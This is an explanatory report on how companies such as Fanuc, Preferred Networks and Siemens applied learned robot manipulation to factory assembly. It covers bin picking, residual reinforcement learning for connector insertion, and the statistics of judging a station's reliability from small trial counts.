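# Companies that brought learned robot manipulation to factory assembly, and their record

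## What assembly asks of a robot and what learning could add

Industrial robots weld, paint and carry parts in factories. Assembly, the joining of parts into a product by inserting, fastening, mating or soldering them, has been harder to automate, and people still do a large share of it. Since about 2015, robot makers, automation firms and start-ups have tried to automate more of it with learned manipulation, in which a robot's motion, or the perception that guides it, comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules alone. These companies include Fanuc and Siemens, two large suppliers of factory automation; start-ups such as Vicarious; Intrinsic, which began as an Alphabet company; and, since 2024, makers of humanoid robots. Cost is one motive. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for robotic assembly, counts assembly among the biggest cost drivers in manufacturing.

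### How a conventional station works

At a typical automated station, a robot arm repeats a motion recorded through waypoint programming. An engineer moves the arm to each position that matters, often with a handheld control unit (the teach pendant), stores the position, and adds commands such as closing the gripper or switching on a tool. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as largely a replay, with little feedback from sensors.

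Replaying a recorded motion only works if the parts lie where they lay during the recording. So a fixture clamps the product in one place, and a feeder presents each loose part in the same position. The arm is rarely too imprecise for the task. The Mitsubishi arm in *ContactDP* (2026), a study of connector insertion, has a repeatability of 0.03 mm, meaning it returns to within about that distance of a stored position. The clearance, or gap between a part and the hole it must enter, is usually several times larger. It is 0.2 to 0.4 mm for the industrial connectors that Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to insert in *SHaRe-RL*. But even a perfectly repeatable arm will miss if the socket has shifted by half a millimetre or the connector is slightly tilted in the gripper.

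Manufacturers often hire a system integrator, a firm that designs, installs and supports the station. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed nine robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Europe. One large robot maker put the cost of integration at four to five times the price of the robot. Manufacturers also described long start-up periods and said they had to call the integrator back for small changes. A carmaker said it was often cheaper to dispose of a line's robots than to reuse them. These are a few companies' estimates from 2020, but *Leveraging Two Robotic Arms for Tight Assembly Performance Gains* (2026) still describes expert programming and complex set-up as a significant bottleneck. If the ratio is even roughly right, learning saves most where it removes fixtures, feeders or weeks of set-up. It can also add costs for cameras,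 computers and collecting training data.

### The steps left to people

Kim and colleagues at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka write that some assembly steps stay manual because parts vary in shape, materials deform, and tolerances are tight. Their example is a station where workers insert and solder the power cables of electric motors.

Cables are particularly hard to handle because they bend as the gripper moves them, so the gripper's position does not determine the tip's. Ribbon cables are harder still, because several terminals share one flexible strip and must be inserted together. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) says this work depends heavily on manual labour and proposes a machine that does it by purely mechanical means, without cameras or force sensors. The machine has so far worked only at laboratory scale. Even so, learning competes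 with special-purpose machinery as well as with people, at least where the volume is high enough to justify the cost of a machine.

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by BMW and the start-up Mimic Robotics, identified about 40 candidate tasks for robots among the manual operations at car plants. The researchers dropped those beyond their robots' reach, payload or dexterity and sorted the tasks they recorded into five groups: routing cables, handling soft parts such as foam and gaskets, inserting rigid parts into fixtures, joining rigid parts with snap-fits or screws, and kitting, which prepares loose parts for assembly by placing them in ordered slots. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) reports similar work in cable routing, connector insertion and precision assembly across industry generally.

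Factories tried adding cameras to handle variation long before the current wave of learning. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that a small change to a part or to the lighting often broke the whole system. The same manufacturer said automation made no sense for products made in small numbers because the set-up took too long. Vision software has improved since 2020, but better software does not by itself remove this second obstacle. Stranghöner and colleagues find the problem worst in small and medium-sized firms, which make many variants in small lots, need failure rates near zero and typically have no automation experts. People do almost all of this small-lot assembly.

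### Three ways to train a robot

Training produces a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce actions that people demonstrated. Micropsi Industries' *How the MIRAI vision system works* (2022) describes a simple commercial example. A worker guides the robot by its wrist through the action, including the variations it may encounter, while a camera records the scene. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recordings. In operation, the camera takes a picture and the policy returns a movement 15 times a second until the action is complete.

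In imitation learning, small errors add up, and the demonstrations may not show how to recover from them. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) tested the method on pegs of five shapes and reported success rates of 76% at a clearance of 1.5 mm, 24% at 0.25 mm and zero at 0.05 mm.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error towards a reward. In assembly, *ATG-MoE* (2026) points out, the reward usually arrives only when the part is in place, so a robot that starts from nothing can fail for a long time without any sign of progress. Failed attempts can also cause damage. To deal with both problems, Stranghöner and colleagues scripted the approach and coarse alignment and left only the insertion to reinforcement learning. An operator supplied demonstrations and could take over at any moment. The controller allowed up to 30 newtons of force in free space but settled at 5 newtons on contact.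 With that help, the robot learned the insertion in under three hours of practice on real hardware.

The two methods often work better together. In *From Reach to Insert*, the robot used imitation learning to bring the peg to the hole and reinforcement learning with touch sensing to insert it. Success rose to 79% at 0.25 mm and 67% at 0.05 mm, far higher than with imitation alone, though about a third of the tightest insertions still failed.

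A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on many tasks, and often on many robots, before adapting it to a particular job. The best-known kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers hope that the model will already have most of the skill a new task requires, so that adapting it takes a few hours of demonstrations instead of an engineering project. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scored 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use and found that even the highest-rated met only a fraction of them. Its last literature search was in October 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, and a language model did much of the scoring under conservative rules. Some newer models are designed for assembly, such as *Facet-0* (2026), which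 installs computer components at clearances of 0.10 to 0.30 mm.

### Learned perception and learned motion

Companies advertise two different products as AI. In learned perception, a trained network takes a camera image and returns a measurement, such as where a part lies or how to grip it, and conventional software computes the movement. Siemens (2025) sells picking software of this kind, Simatic Robot Pick AI Pro, which returns gripping poses for unfamiliar objects within milliseconds but is for warehouses, not assembly. In learned motion, the network outputs the movement itself. The robot maker Universal Robots makes this distinction when it describes Micropsi's MIRAI, which generates movements in real time instead of individual measurements.

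Even then, the learned part of the task can be short. In a MIRAI installation, the robot's ordinary program runs the predictable motions, the learned controller takes over for something like the last few millimetres above a socket, and then the ordinary program resumes.

The difference between learned perception and learned motion matters for assembly because a measurement made before contact cannot correct for a cable that bends or a connector that slips during insertion. Learned motion can correct for these if the training covered them, but engineers have to judge it mainly by testing because nobody wrote the behaviour down. Arms that sense contact forces and give way, without any learning, have existed since the late 1980s, and Sanneman and colleagues found manufacturers using them for loose-fitting parts. So a factory full of "AI robots" may be good evidence that learned perception works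 without being evidence that learned motion does.

### How reliable a station has to be

Cycle time is how long a station takes per unit, and takt time is how often the line must complete a unit. A station that attempts one insertion every 30 seconds makes 1,920 attempts in a 16-hour day. If 1% fail, the station stops about 19 times a day; if 0.1% fail, it stops about twice. If a worker needs one minute to clear each fault, 19 stops take up 2% of the working day. At ten minutes each, they take up more than three hours.

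Most products need more than one assembly step, and the success rates of the steps multiply. If ten steps each succeed 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the unit, then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of units come out complete. Completing 99% of units requires a success rate of about 99.9% at every step. This calculation is simplified because a robot that detects a failed insertion can often back off and try again. Retrying helps a lot when the failure was due to chance, but very little when the pin is bent. An undetected failure is worse than a stop, because the faulty unit continues down the line.

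Established robots have set a high standard. A carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that a robot must run roughly 24 hours a day, seven days a week, for at least seven years, which at 30 seconds a cycle comes to more than seven million cycles. Kim and colleagues say learned controllers need near-perfect success under the factory's own quality checks, a cycle time comparable to a human worker's, safety around people, and the ability to train on little data. Speed matters as much as success, because a policy that never fails but takes two minutes a cycle would need four stations to keep up with a line that finishes a unit every 30 seconds.

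### What a test can show

Published tests are tiny next to these numbers. Chisari and colleagues ran 18 or 20 trials per method on each of their main tasks, and *Facet-0* reports 20 per task. In one of the BMW and Mimic tasks, the robot placed soft foam covers into slots in 20 out of 20 trials, but that doesn't show that its failure rate is zero.

Let p be the true failure rate and assume that trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

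(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Cook (2010) explains this shortcut, known as the rule of three, in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*.

Twenty trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 15%. At the station in the example, a 15% failure rate would mean nearly 290 stops a day. In the BMW and Mimic study, a version of the model trained only on the foam covers succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, which hints that the true failure rate was not zero. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

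A working station gets through 3,000 insertions in a day and a half. Laboratories rarely run that many because real attempts use up time and equipment and often need a person to supervise or reset them (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). When companies publish production records, these are therefore far more informative than demonstrations. If a test includes failures, the rule of three no longer applies, and estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

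It is also generous to assume that the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory robots, warns that each job in a continuous run depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. Three thousand insertions with one batch of connectors under the same lighting are weak evidence of how a robot will perform on the next batch.

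### From demonstration to wide use

This report distinguishes four stages of adoption. A demonstration is a robot doing the task in a laboratory, at a trade fair or in a mock-up of a station. A pilot is a trial at a customer's site whose output the customer does not yet depend on. In a production deployment, the line relies on the robot, and the robot's output goes into products for sale. Repeated deployment is the same system in production at several sites, and it gives the first real evidence that the cost of integration falls with each installation.

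A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen shows how wide the first gap can be. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. They adapted π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to put a bag of accessories into a box, a packaging task more forgiving than most assembly. The team first worked out the method in a mock-up at a Siemens laboratory, then spent about two weeks on the factory floor, where they collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data. They installed extra lights, and fixtures to hold the box and the bin still, the kind of equipment that learning was supposed to make less necessary. They required 70% success before moving to the next round of training. The final policy fell short of their expectations, and they traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of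 the objects.

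## From 2015: Fanuc and Preferred Networks

Fanuc, based at the foot of Mount Fuji, makes industrial robots, machine tools and the electronic controls that run them. In June 2015 it agreed to do joint research with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company little more than a year old. Early in 2016 Preferred Networks had 30 engineers and researchers, according to *How AI Revolutionizes Robotics and Automotive Industries* by its chief research officer, Hido (2016).

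The partners wanted to apply machine learning across everything Fanuc made. In Preferred Networks' *June 10 Announcement for R&D alliance with FANUC Corporation*, they described machines that would teach themselves, learn to cooperate and detect their own faults, eventually leading to factories that never stop. Fanuc then bought a stake in Preferred Networks. The terms published in August were 900 million yen for new shares equal to 6.0% of the company, valuing it at 15 billion yen (Preferred Networks, 2015). The August goals included "complex and non-repetitive behaviors", which could describe assembly, but the partners did not mention assembly in either announcement or set a date for a product.

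### The overnight bin-picking demonstration

In December 2015, at the International Robot Exhibition in Tokyo, Fanuc showed a robot that had taught itself bin picking, which means taking loose parts one at a time from a container. The parts were metal cylinders in a jumbled pile. Normally an engineer writes and tunes the rules for choosing a cylinder and a place to grip it. Fanuc's robot worked these out by practice, roughly as follows:

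1. A depth camera records how far away each point in the bin is.
2. The robot chooses a spot, lowers its suction gripper there and tries to lift a part.
3. It stores the attempt as a success if a part comes up and as a failure if not, so nobody has to label the data.
4. A neural network trains on the stored attempts. It takes the depth image around a spot and predicts whether a pick there will work.
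5. The robot uses these predictions to choose its next spots, and the cycle repeats through the night.

The NZ Herald reported that the robot began with almost no skill and reached about 90% accuracy in eight hours. Eight robots sharing their data could reach that level in one hour. A veteran Fanuc engineer would have needed several days to write a program that came close. Hido made a more modest comparison, telling MIT Technology Review that 90% was almost the same as an expert's program would achieve. The IEEE Computer Society, summarising an article by Ryo Miyajima of Preferred Networks, also described the system as on a par with conventional ones, so the gain was mostly in engineering time.

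Eight robots sharing data did the same amount of practice in an hour as one robot did overnight, so the wait was shorter but the total remained eight robot-hours. A factory with a single picking station would still have to wait overnight, unless it could start from a network trained elsewhere.

MIT Technology Review called the method reinforcement learning. Bin picking is an easy case for reinforcement learning because each attempt comes down to one decision, and the robot finds out within seconds whether it was right. An insertion takes a series of small corrections before any reward. A failed pick also does little harm, because the part usually stays in the bin and the robot can try again. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time gets a part within two tries 99% of the time. At a station that makes 1,920 insertions a day, the same success rate would mean 192 failures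 a day, some of which would damage parts.

Preferred Networks kept working on picking. It used two Fanuc arms in its entry for the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in handling warehouse goods. Tan (2017), in *Preferred Networks during ICRA*, reports that its improved bin-picking system also handled objects it had not encountered before at a 2017 robotics conference, including the venue's paper cups.

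### From demonstration to products

In April 2016 Fanuc announced the FIELD system (FANUC Intelligent Edge Link and Drive), a way to deliver this kind of software to factories. It would connect machine tools, robots and sensors and process their data inside the plant. According to Preferred Networks' *Manufacturing Automation Leaders Collaborate* (2016), Cisco and Rockwell Automation would supply networks and computing equipment, Preferred Networks would supply deep-learning software, and outside developers could write applications. Most of the promised benefits concerned reliability and output across the plant, and bin picking was the only handling task the partners named.

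That October Fanuc brought in the chipmaker Nvidia. Fanuc was still saying that eight robots could learn in one hour what took one robot eight. MIT Technology Review's *Japanese Robotics Giant Gives Its Arms Some Brains* describes a plan for a central computer to train models for all the robots in a factory and send the models to each machine. Yezhou Yang, who ran a robot-learning laboratory at Arizona State University, expected operators to treat such a robot as a black box and asked what would happen when something went wrong.

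The first joint products went on sale in 2017. Preferred Networks announced most of the joint products in *FANUC’s new AI functions utilizing machine learning and deep learning* (2018) and *FANUC’s new AI functions that utilize machine learning and deep learning* (2019). Its undated web page *Manufacturing* lists six functions and marks two as proofs of concept.

| Function | What it learns | Status |
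|---|---|---|
| AI Thermal Displacement Compensation | How temperature changes shift a machine tool's cut | On sale for wire-cutting machines from November 2017; shipping for machining centres from March 2018 |
| AI Servo Tuning | Motor-control settings that reduce vibration | Shipping planned for April 2018 |
| AI Bin Picking | Which part in the bin to pick next | Shipping from April 2018 |
| AI Backflow Monitor | Signs of abnormal operation | Released in 2017 or later |
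| AI Servo Monitor | What motor torque looks like in normal operation, so that it can warn of a breakdown | Proof of concept from August 2019 |
| AI Error Proofing | Whether a part in a photograph is good or bad | Release planned for August 2019, but marked as a proof of concept on the web page |

AI Bin Picking reached customers 28 months after the demonstration. Toru Nishikawa, the head of Preferred Networks, called it the first product to apply deep learning to robots. The product sounds narrower than the demonstration. The software scored the objects in the bin and learned a good order for picking them, and a customer could raise the success rate by training a model for a particular part type. That is closer to learned perception than to learned motion, though Preferred Networks classes it as both vision and control. The companies promised a higher success rate and less manual set-up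 but gave no figures for either. The 2018 announcement reported a measured improvement only for machining centres, where thermal compensation made cutting about 40% more accurate than Fanuc's existing function did.

### Whether any of it joined parts

None of the six functions inserts, fastens or mates parts. AI Error Proofing comes closest, since it can check that parts are present after a person or another machine has assembled them.

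Fanuc robots do assemble products, but that doesn't show that they use learning to join parts. In the programme for its May 2026 open house, Fanuc (2026) listed screw tightening and small-parts assembly among the uses of its collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people. It advertised "AI high speed bin picking" but did not present either assembly task as an AI function. Fanuc also sells force sensors that help an arm guide a part into a hole, but these use conventional force control programmed by engineers. A customer or integrator could still have put its own learned software on a Fanuc arm without Fanuc announcing it, so the product list is better evidence of what Fanuc was ready to sell than of what customers did.

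The choice of products makes sense because their mistakes do less harm than mistakes in learned insertion. A false alarm from AI Servo Monitor leads to an unnecessary motor inspection, and when AI Bin Picking chooses badly, the robot picks again. Several of the functions also use temperatures or motor torques that a machine tool can measure during ordinary operation, so Fanuc did not have to build a training station for each customer's product, as it would have for learned insertion.

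### Learned peg insertion in 2017

Learned insertion worked in a laboratory before AI Bin Picking went on sale. Inoue, De Magistris and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks*, trained an arm to put a steel peg into a hole only 10 micrometres (0.01 mm) wider than the peg. The arm was accurate only to within 60 micrometres, so it could not insert the peg just by moving to a stored position and pushing. The researchers worked at IBM Research in Tokyo and at Yaskawa, a robot maker that competes with Fanuc.

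The robot used a sensor to measure forces and twisting moments, and it estimated the peg's position from its joint angles, without a camera. The team trained one small network to find the hole and another to insert the peg. While searching, the robot pressed the peg against the plate with 20 newtons and slid it in one of four directions until it dropped in. During insertion, the robot pushed down, either straight or while tilting the peg in one of four directions, until the peg was 19 mm deep. Both networks kept some memory of earlier sensor readings, which helped because a movement's effect appeared only two control cycles later.

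Each attempt earned a single reward at the end. If the robot succeeded in k steps out of a permitted maximum of k_max, the reward was

r = 1 − k/k_max

so faster attempts scored higher. A failed search cost more the further the peg had strayed from the hole, and a failed insertion cost more the less deep the peg had gone. A robot that had never succeeded could therefore still tell a near miss from a bad one.

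The training method, Q-learning, estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a when the sensors show state s. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With repetition, the reward at the end of an attempt raises the estimates for the movements that led to it. The robot started with random movements and increasingly chose the best-scoring ones over at most 230 attempts.

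After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each configuration. It took 3.47 seconds on average when it started 1 mm from the hole and 4.68 seconds when it started 3 mm away. With a slightly looser peg and the plate tilted by 1.6 degrees, it took 4.36 seconds. Inoue and colleagues compared these results with the catalogue figures for Motofit, a Yaskawa product that searches for the hole in fixed patterns under force control. Motofit took about five seconds and tolerated starting errors of up to 1 mm and 1 degree.

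Motofit could also handle a clearance of 10 micrometres, so the insertion was already possible without learning. Learning made it somewhat faster, allowed larger starting errors and replaced the manual tuning of search parameters, which Inoue and colleagues set out to avoid. The comparison is rough because they did not run Motofit on the same rig.

By the rule of three, 100 successes in a row exclude only failure rates above about 3%, which would still allow nearly 60 failures a day at the same station. Every trial began with the peg already in the gripper and touching the plate, and the team trained the robot from scratch for each configuration. Training ran on a laptop, and the finished networks also ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, so computing power was not the obstacle. A factory would have needed the method to work across different parts, materials and robots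 without retraining each time.

Inoue and colleagues planned to work on that. They wanted to pool data from many robots, train a more general model in the cloud and deliver "skill as a service" to new production lines. It is unclear whether Yaskawa turned the research into a product, but the company now uses AI-equipped robots for assembly. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* describes Motoman Next robots assembling other robots at a Yaskawa factory that entered full operation in July 2026. Letting the robots retry on their own raised the success rate for screw fastening from 99% to more than 99.9%, so another attempt could fix at least nine in ten of the original failures. These robots are joining parts in production, but the article credits their ability to plan and retry, and it mentions neither a trained fastening motion nor the 2017 study. Siemens began experimenting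 with connectors in 2018.

### Fanuc's new partners in 2025 and 2026

At the Tokyo robot exhibition in December 2025, ten years after the bin-picking demonstration, Fanuc launched what it calls a physical AI system. Its approach had changed since FIELD, and it now opened its robots to other companies' AI through standard programming tools, including Python and ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. FIELD remained in a smaller role, and the 2026 open-house programme lists its Basic Package under factory-monitoring software. In its 2026 announcements about physical AI, Fanuc credits Nvidia and Google and does not mention Preferred Networks.

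Nvidia mainly provides simulation and computing. *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (Fanuc America, 2026) describes virtual copies of factories in which manufacturers can train robots, Nvidia computers for running AI models, and software that turns spoken commands into Python code. Nvidia (2026) described a similar role for Fanuc in its own announcement that month, and cited the start-up Skild AI's work with Foxconn as its example of high-precision assembly.

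Fanuc has also started to test learned motion. Its website labels its imitation-learning work with GR00T, Nvidia's robot foundation model, a "Proof of Concept". At the May 2026 open house, two Fanuc arms used the model to fold T-shirts. An operator had first performed the task with the robots, and the trained model then generated their movements in real time from camera images. Folding is a fair test of whether a policy can adapt, because cloth changes shape as the robot handles it, but it involves no tight clearances or insertion forces. Fanuc (2026) also wrote that its simulation tools could now reproduce cable handling, insertion and assembly with high precision. Developers can use such simulations to train a policy, but Fanuc did not report that anyone had yet used a policy trained this way on a production line.

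Its agreement with Google, also in May, covers an AI agent that operates robots from written or spoken requests, support for software from Google's robotics unit Intrinsic, and a place in the testing programme for Google DeepMind's robot models. Fanuc (2026) reported at the same time that it had shipped more than 1,000 robots for "Physical AI related applications" since the December exhibition. According to The Next Web, 1.1 million Fanuc robots are already in factories, so the new shipments equal about 0.1% of them. The trade magazine Seisanzai Japan reported the figure as 1,000 "physical AI robot systems", which is a stronger claim, because a robot sold for a related application could be going to a research laboratory or to a customer who will use AI only to recognise parts.

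Fanuc was a little more specific in July, when it opened talks with Fujitsu about working together. Fanuc (2026) gave two examples of real-world use: operating robots by spoken instruction, and using AI agents for kitting, which supplies parts to an assembly line but does not join them. Apart from welding, the only joining tasks listed in Fanuc's 2026 open-house programme are screw tightening and small-parts assembly. Fanuc does not indicate there that either task uses learned motion or runs on a customer's line.

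In September Fanuc's American subsidiary announced a partnership with Palladyne AI, whose software helps robots respond to changes around them. Nordqvist (2026), in *FANUC and Palladyne target the cost of adapting factory robots*, found no customer orders, launch date or measured savings in the announcement. In October the subsidiary announced its next showcase for AI, at a packaging trade fair (Fanuc America, 2026).

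## From 2018: Siemens and learned connector insertion

Fanuc applied AI to picking parts and monitoring machines. Siemens researchers in the United States worked on insertion instead, and in 2018 they published their first results with the University of California, Berkeley. Siemens sells the controllers and software that run factories but does not build robots, so it had good reason to want a method that would work on other companies' robot arms.

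In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink, Bahl and colleagues argued for learning on the grounds that tuning a controller for a task with contact might cost about as much as the robot. Friction and contact are hard to model, so engineers tune by trial and error, and the controller handles only the situations they anticipated. Reinforcement learning could take over the tuning, but a robot that starts from nothing needs a lot of practice and can do damage along the way, so the team chose residual reinforcement learning as a compromise.

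### A fixed controller plus a learned correction

In residual reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a simple controller for the easy part of the task, and a neural network learns a correction to it. The robot carries out the sum of the two:

u = π_H(s) + π_θ(s)

Here s is the sensor readings and u is the movement command. The hand-written controller, π_H, stays fixed, and training adjusts only θ, the numbers inside the network that produces the correction π_θ.

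Johannink and colleagues justified the split by dividing the reward into two parts. One part depends only on the robot, such as how close the gripper is to its target, and ordinary controllers already handle this well. The other depends on the objects the robot touches, where models of contact fail. The robot can move the objects only by moving itself, so the two parts affect each other and the network has to train with the fixed controller running.

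The learning algorithm stores the correction it chose and the sensor readings before and after, but not the fixed controller's share of the movement, which it treats as part of how the robot responds. The team could therefore use standard reinforcement learning algorithms unchanged. The fixed controller also brings the part roughly to the right place from the first attempt, so the robot practices near the goal.

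In the 2018 test, a simplified stand-in for assembly, a robot arm had to lower a block into a gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the fixed controller and the residual policy each succeeded in all 20 trials. When the team turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the fixed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the residual policy, after less than three hours of training, in 15. Because the gap was wide and the blocks were loose, the task tested gentle contact more than insertion with tight clearance.

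The same month, Silver, Allen and colleagues at MIT published essentially the same method in *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), but they tested it only in simulation.

### One insertion with the socket 1 mm off

For connectors, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, used about the simplest fixed controller there is. At each step it moves the gripper by a set fraction of the remaining distance to the goal:

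π_H(s) = −k_p(x − x*)

The gripper's position is x, and x* is the position it should reach when the plug is fully in. The team set the fraction k_p to 1 in both horizontal directions and 0.3 in the vertical direction. If the arm follows its commands exactly, the first step brings the plug directly above the assumed socket position, and every step, including the first, covers 30% of the remaining height. The plug starts 50 mm up, so it has 35 mm to go after one step, about 8 mm after five and 1.4 mm after ten.

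If the real socket is at horizontal position 0 but x* is wrong by 1 mm, the controller's target is +1 mm. The plug comes down beside the opening and stops on the rim. The controller keeps pressing down because the plug is still above its target height. Its horizontal command is −1 × (1 − 1) = 0 because the gripper is already at the horizontal target. The formula therefore never moves the plug sideways, and the attempt fails.

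The learned correction has to supply the missing millimetre. Suppose it outputs −1 mm:

u = −1 × (1 − 1) + (−1) = −1 mm

The plug moves over the opening. But the fixed controller now registers an error and commands the gripper back towards +1 mm, so the correction has to continue:

u = −1 × (0 − 1) + (−1) = 0 mm

The network therefore has to hold the correction at −1 mm at every step until the plug is in, and it has to get the direction right. If x* were 1 mm off to the other side, the same output would double the error to 2 mm. In the camera version of the experiment, the network could infer the direction only from the image.

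The correction may also have to add downward force. As the plug nears the bottom of the socket, the fixed controller commands smaller movements and so presses less hard, just when the plug is rubbing against the socket.

### The 2019 connector experiment

Schoettler and colleagues used a Sawyer, a seven-jointed arm from the start-up Rethink Robotics, and three connectors from a task board that NIST, the US standards institute, developed to test assembly robots. The USB connector was the easiest to insert. The D-Sub, which has several pins to line up, needed a more exact position and a harder push. The Model-E, a waterproof connector made by Misumi, was the most difficult because of its edges and grooves. USB plugs became easier to insert as they wore down, so the team replaced them from time to time.

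The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

- **Image.** The robot received a 32×32 grayscale picture and nothing else. The reward rose as the picture came closer, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of the finished insertion.
- **Electrical signal.** The robot earned 1 if the connection was live and 0 if not. The team could detect this automatically only for USB.
- **Distance and force.** The robot earned more for getting closer to the target and lost reward for pressing too hard. Once the plug was in, pressing down earned reward instead.

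The distance-and-force reward takes an engineer time to design and requires knowing where the socket is. A factory can much more easily provide a photograph or an electrical test, and connections are already tested on many electronics production lines.

After training, the team ran each policy 25 times with the exact socket position and 25 times with a 1 mm error in that position. The table gives the success rates for the fixed controller and for the policies that learned from images. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

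| Method | USB: exact / 1 mm off | D-Sub: exact / 1 mm off | Model-E: exact / 1 mm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller alone | 100% / 60% | 100% / 44% | 52% / 24% |
| Learning from scratch (SAC) | 36% / 32% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Learning with human demonstrations | 88% / 60% | 52% / 52% | 20% / 20% |
| Residual learning (SAC) | 100% / 80% | 100% / 64% | 100% / 76% |
| Residual learning (TD3) | 0% / 0% | 52% / 52% | 0% / 0% |

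Residual learning with SAC had the best results on every connector. Learning from scratch did badly partly because the robot was sometimes rewarded for lowering the plug in front of the socket or behind it, where the picture looked almost right. In residual learning, the fixed controller kept the plug close enough to the socket to prevent this.

When given the exact socket position, though, the fixed controller inserted the USB and D-Sub plugs every time. A factory with a good fixture would have gained nothing from using learning for those two plugs. Learning helped when the position was uncertain or the connector was as hard to insert as the Model-E.

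The results also depended heavily on the algorithm. When TD3 replaced SAC, the success rate of image-based residual learning fell from 100% to zero on USB and Model-E. The team thinks this happened because TD3 quickly starts repeating whatever worked early in training, while SAC keeps some randomness in its movements and adjusts the amount. Both algorithms are respected, so an engineer who tried only TD3 could have concluded that the method did not work.

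The electrical reward did about as well as the images. With it, SAC inserted the USB connector 88% of the time when given the exact position and 84% of the time with 1 mm errors. No method did better than 84% on any connector with those errors.

### What 25 runs can establish

Twenty-five runs are enough to show a large difference. On the Model-E with 1 mm errors, residual learning succeeded 19 times and the fixed controller 6 times. If the two were equally good, a gap that wide would turn up less than once in a thousand such comparisons. Schoettler and colleagues report residual learning's result as 76% in their table, which is 19 out of 25, but as 16 out of 25 in their text. Even with 16 successes, a gap that wide would turn up by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons.

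The D-Sub result is much weaker. The scores with errors were 16 and 11 out of 25, and two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The same is true for USB, where the scores were 20 and 15. The same controller scored higher on all three connectors, which is some evidence of a real difference, but only the Model-E result is convincing by itself.

The runs establish very little about performance in production. By the 3/n rule, 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or about 230 stops a day at a station that makes 1,920 insertions a day. For the Model-E with errors, 19 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 89%. Training the same method again could also produce a better or worse policy, and 25 runs per condition are too few to measure that variation as well.

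### Programmed search as a rival

The fixed controller was easy to beat because it only kept pushing after it missed. Industrial insertion controllers commonly search by pressing the plug down, lifting it if it meets resistance, and trying again at another point, chosen at random or along a spiral. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020) added both kinds of search to their next comparison, which used the same Model-E plug and a 3D-printed gear that had to go onto a shaft.

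Random search inserted the plug in every trial, even when the assumed position was off by up to 3 mm. It took 9.7 seconds on average. The residual policy of 2019 had succeeded in 76% of trials with errors of 1 mm. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the team had since written a controller for the Sawyer that was accurate to within 0.1 mm, compared with about 1 mm for the manufacturer's default. Still, a few lines of conventional search code on a well-controlled arm seem to have been enough for the hardest connector in the earlier study.

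The new learning method was meant to fix a different weakness, the need to train from scratch for every part. It worked in three stages:

1. In simulation, the robot practised putting a square block into a square hole. The team varied the block's size, the error in the hole's position and the length of the robot's steps, so that the robot met a whole family of insertion tasks.
2. One network learned to condense a record of recent attempts into a short code that describes the task at hand. A second network, the policy, learned to choose movements from this code and the gripper's position.
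3. On the real robot, both networks stayed as they were. The robot made an attempt, added it to the record, updated the code and tried again.

The robot adapted to each real task in under 20 attempts. Training from scratch on the real robot took 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the resulting policy never inserted the plug when the position was off by 3 mm. Unlike in 2019, the robot also had to pick up each part before inserting it. It used a camera image of the part's underside to measure how far off-center the part sat in the gripper and adjusted its goal to match, but it did not correct for rotation.

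On the plug, the adapted policy and random search both succeeded in every trial. The policy was slightly faster, at 8.2 seconds, but the difference is well within the scatter of the measurements. Learning had a clearer advantage on the gear. With errors of up to 2 mm, random search succeeded in 32% of trials and spiral search in 80%, and the spiral took 17.3 seconds. The adapted policy succeeded every time and took 8.0 seconds.

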